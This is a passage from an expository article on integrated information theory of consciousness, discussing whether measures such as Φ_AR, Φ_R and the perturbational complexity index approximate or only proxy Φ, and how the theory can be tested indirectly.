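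The difference is most extreme in a large grid of logic gates that are all off. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that IIT assigns such grids a Φ that grows without limit with their size. Every time-series measure gives them zero, as it does for the silent pair of units described at the start. Barrett and colleagues reply that a high Φ does not have to mean a rich conscious life, and suggest also considering how much the integrated structure changes over time and how complex it is. The silent grid scores as low as possible on both. This makes IIT's result less strange, but the time-series measures still give zero where IIT gives a large Φ.

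Barrett and Seth note that one can estimate a system's transition probabilities by observing it without intervening, if it visits every state many times. The record must also include every unit that affects the others, since a hidden common input can otherwise look like a connection. A small simulated network with constant noise can meet both conditions, but brain recordings meet neither.

### Proxies and approximations

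Barrett and colleagues object to the common description of time-series measures as approximations to Φ. In their usage, one quantity approximates another only if both have definite values and one can bound the difference between them. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket because physicists can calculate how large the error might be. A country's gross domestic product is only a *proxy* for its standard of living, because it provides some information about it but no formula connects the two.

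By this standard, the transfer entropy between two EEG channels is a proxy for the flow of information in the cortex beneath them, however precisely one estimates it. The distinction between proxies and approximations is useful, but another of the paper's examples does not fit it. Barrett and colleagues count Granger causality as an approximation to transfer entropy that leaves out the nonlinear part. When the data are not Gaussian, that part can be all of the transfer entropy. In the system of random signs described earlier, channel 2 determines whether channel 1 changes sign, so the transfer entropy from channel 2 to channel 1 is 0.693 nats, but the Granger causality is zero. By the paper's definition, Granger causality is therefore only a proxy unless one has good reason to think that the data are close to Gaussian.

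Φ_AR approximates whole-minus-sum Φ only when the data are nearly Gaussian, and even then it is only a proxy for the Φ that the theory defines. Correlations with exact Φ in tiny simulated networks do not make it more than a proxy, because two measures can correlate across systems and still differ greatly for any one of them.

Researchers can still use these measures. Barrett and Mediano say that time-series measures avoid the problems they identify in exact Φ, and that any of them could be tested for correlation with consciousness. A clinical monitor based on Φ_R could work even if Φ had no definite value for the patients' brains.

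These measures provide only weak evidence about the theory. Whole-minus-sum Φ did not fall under anaesthesia in any of the four species in the fMRI comparison, but nobody takes this as a refutation of IIT, because the measure is only a proxy. For the same reason, the fall in Φ_R in the same data cannot confirm that consciousness is identical to Φ. Disagreement among the measures weakens the evidence further, since a researcher with several proxies to choose from can usually find one that moves in the predicted direction.

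### Weak IIT

Some researchers accept that Φ is out of reach and pursue a more modest aim. In 2022, Mediano and colleagues, including Barrett and Seth, proposed distinguishing *strong IIT* from *weak IIT*. Strong IIT is the claim that consciousness is identical to the theory's mathematical quantities in every physical system. Under weak IIT, researchers look for measurable features of brain activity, related to information and integration, that vary with consciousness and help to explain it, without claiming that these features *are* consciousness or would indicate it in something very unlike a brain.

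This programme favours the older and simpler mathematics. *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) uses the 2008 version of IIT because later versions depart from standard information theory and have more convoluted algorithms that apply only to small discrete systems. This is a good practical reason, but results from this line of work therefore concern ideas that the theory's developers have since revised.

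In *Separating weak integrated information theory into inspired and aspirational approaches*, Leung and Tsuchiya (2023) object that weak IIT covers two different kinds of research. *Aspirational* work, such as Leung's own study of anaesthetised flies, keeps as much of IIT's framework as it can and states where it compromises. *IIT-inspired* work borrows only the general ideas of information and integration. Leung and Tsuchiya regard this choice as arbitrary, because IIT draws its measures from several properties of experience taken together, including that experience exists for the subject who has it and that it has a structure. Information means something different when it is only what an outside observer can decode from a signal.

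Leung and Tsuchiya place most time-series measures in the aspirational group. They exclude information decomposition, the method behind Φ_R, because it defines integration differently from IIT and they find its link to the theory unclear. They therefore consider Φ_R, which has given the most consistent results in brain recordings, to be among the measures furthest from IIT.

Their criticism matters to anyone who wants to test IIT, but much less to someone who wants a good marker of consciousness, since a marker can be useful whatever its origins. Weak IIT must then be justified by its predictions, however. If Φ_R tracks arousal no better than ordinary correlation or the slope of the power spectrum, calling it integrated information adds nothing.

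### The perturbational complexity index

The most successful proxy to come out of IIT is the *perturbational complexity index* (PCI). It is not a time-series measure in the sense used so far, because it requires a disturbance. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the procedure:

1. Stimulate the cortex through the skull with a magnetic pulse and record the EEG for the next 300 milliseconds.
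2. Estimate where in the cortex the response occurred, and use a statistical test to mark each location at each moment as active (1) or inactive (0).
3. Compress the resulting table with the Lempel–Ziv algorithm. PCI is its complexity after normalisation.

PCI is high when the response spreads widely and differs from place to place, and low when the response stays near the stimulated spot or looks the same everywhere, because it then compresses well. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* describes a PCI of zero as complete integration, but this is misleading because a pulse that evokes no response would also give a PCI of zero.

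According to Barrett and colleagues, PCI is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest, and clinicians have used it to assess patients with brain injuries. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* cites values of 0.19 to 0.31 for patients in a vegetative state, who show no sign of awareness, and 0.32 to 0.49 for minimally conscious patients. Researchers generally take values below 0.31 to indicate unconsciousness.

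*Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review, reports that others have validated PCI in a large benchmark population and that the background EEG pattern does not affect how sensitively it detects consciousness. This is an important advantage over Φ from undisturbed recordings, where a change in the brain's rhythms can change the result even if its connections stay the same.

PCI's success supports the broad idea that consciousness requires activity that is both widespread and varied, but provides little evidence for IIT's specific claims. Barrett and colleagues consider the results equally compatible with weaker versions of IIT and arguably with rival theories, such as global neuronal workspace theory, which links consciousness to the broadcasting of information across the brain. They also note that no mathematical link between PCI and Φ is possible for a realistic model of the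 whole brain as long as Φ has no definite value for such a model.

The disturbance is also much cruder than the theory requires. Leung and Tsuchiya point out that a magnetic pulse stimulates a large patch of cortex at once, while IIT requires setting the system to each of its possible states. A single pulse can show that activity spreads, but it cannot reveal the full causal structure, and PCI does not indicate *what* a person is experiencing. PCI's success also does not validate Φ_AR, Φ* or Φ_R, which use no stimulation and measure something else.

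### Tests that do not compute Φ

Albantakis and colleagues accept that any practical causal model of a brain will be incomplete, but hold that it can still capture what matters for a prediction. On this view, researchers can test IIT through its consequences, such as its account of the experience of space, which it attributes to neurons connected in a grid. Barrett and colleagues count this account of space among the theory's achievements and note that it does not depend on a value for Φ. In the simple models involved, one only needs to know which groups of units cannot be divided without cutting a connection.

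The best-known test so far, which the Cogitate Consortium published in 2025, was also indirect. In this adversarial collaboration, supporters of IIT and of global neuronal workspace theory committed to opposing predictions. According to Barrett and colleagues, it examined where in the brain the basis of consciousness lies and which patterns of functional connectivity accompany it. It did not compute Φ or any proxy for it, so its results bear on IIT's claims about the brain but neither support nor undermine the measures in the preceding sections.

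Another collaboration, INTREPID, examines the difference between what a system does and what it could do. IIT predicts that silent neurons contribute to experience if they are able to fire, but not if they are unable to. Researchers can try to test this by inactivating neurons that were already quiet and checking whether the experience changes. Barrett and colleagues describe this as a test of a core claim of the theory, but caution that resting neurons are never completely silent. A time-series measure could not replace the experiment, because a recording of silent neurons looks the same whether or not they are able to fire.
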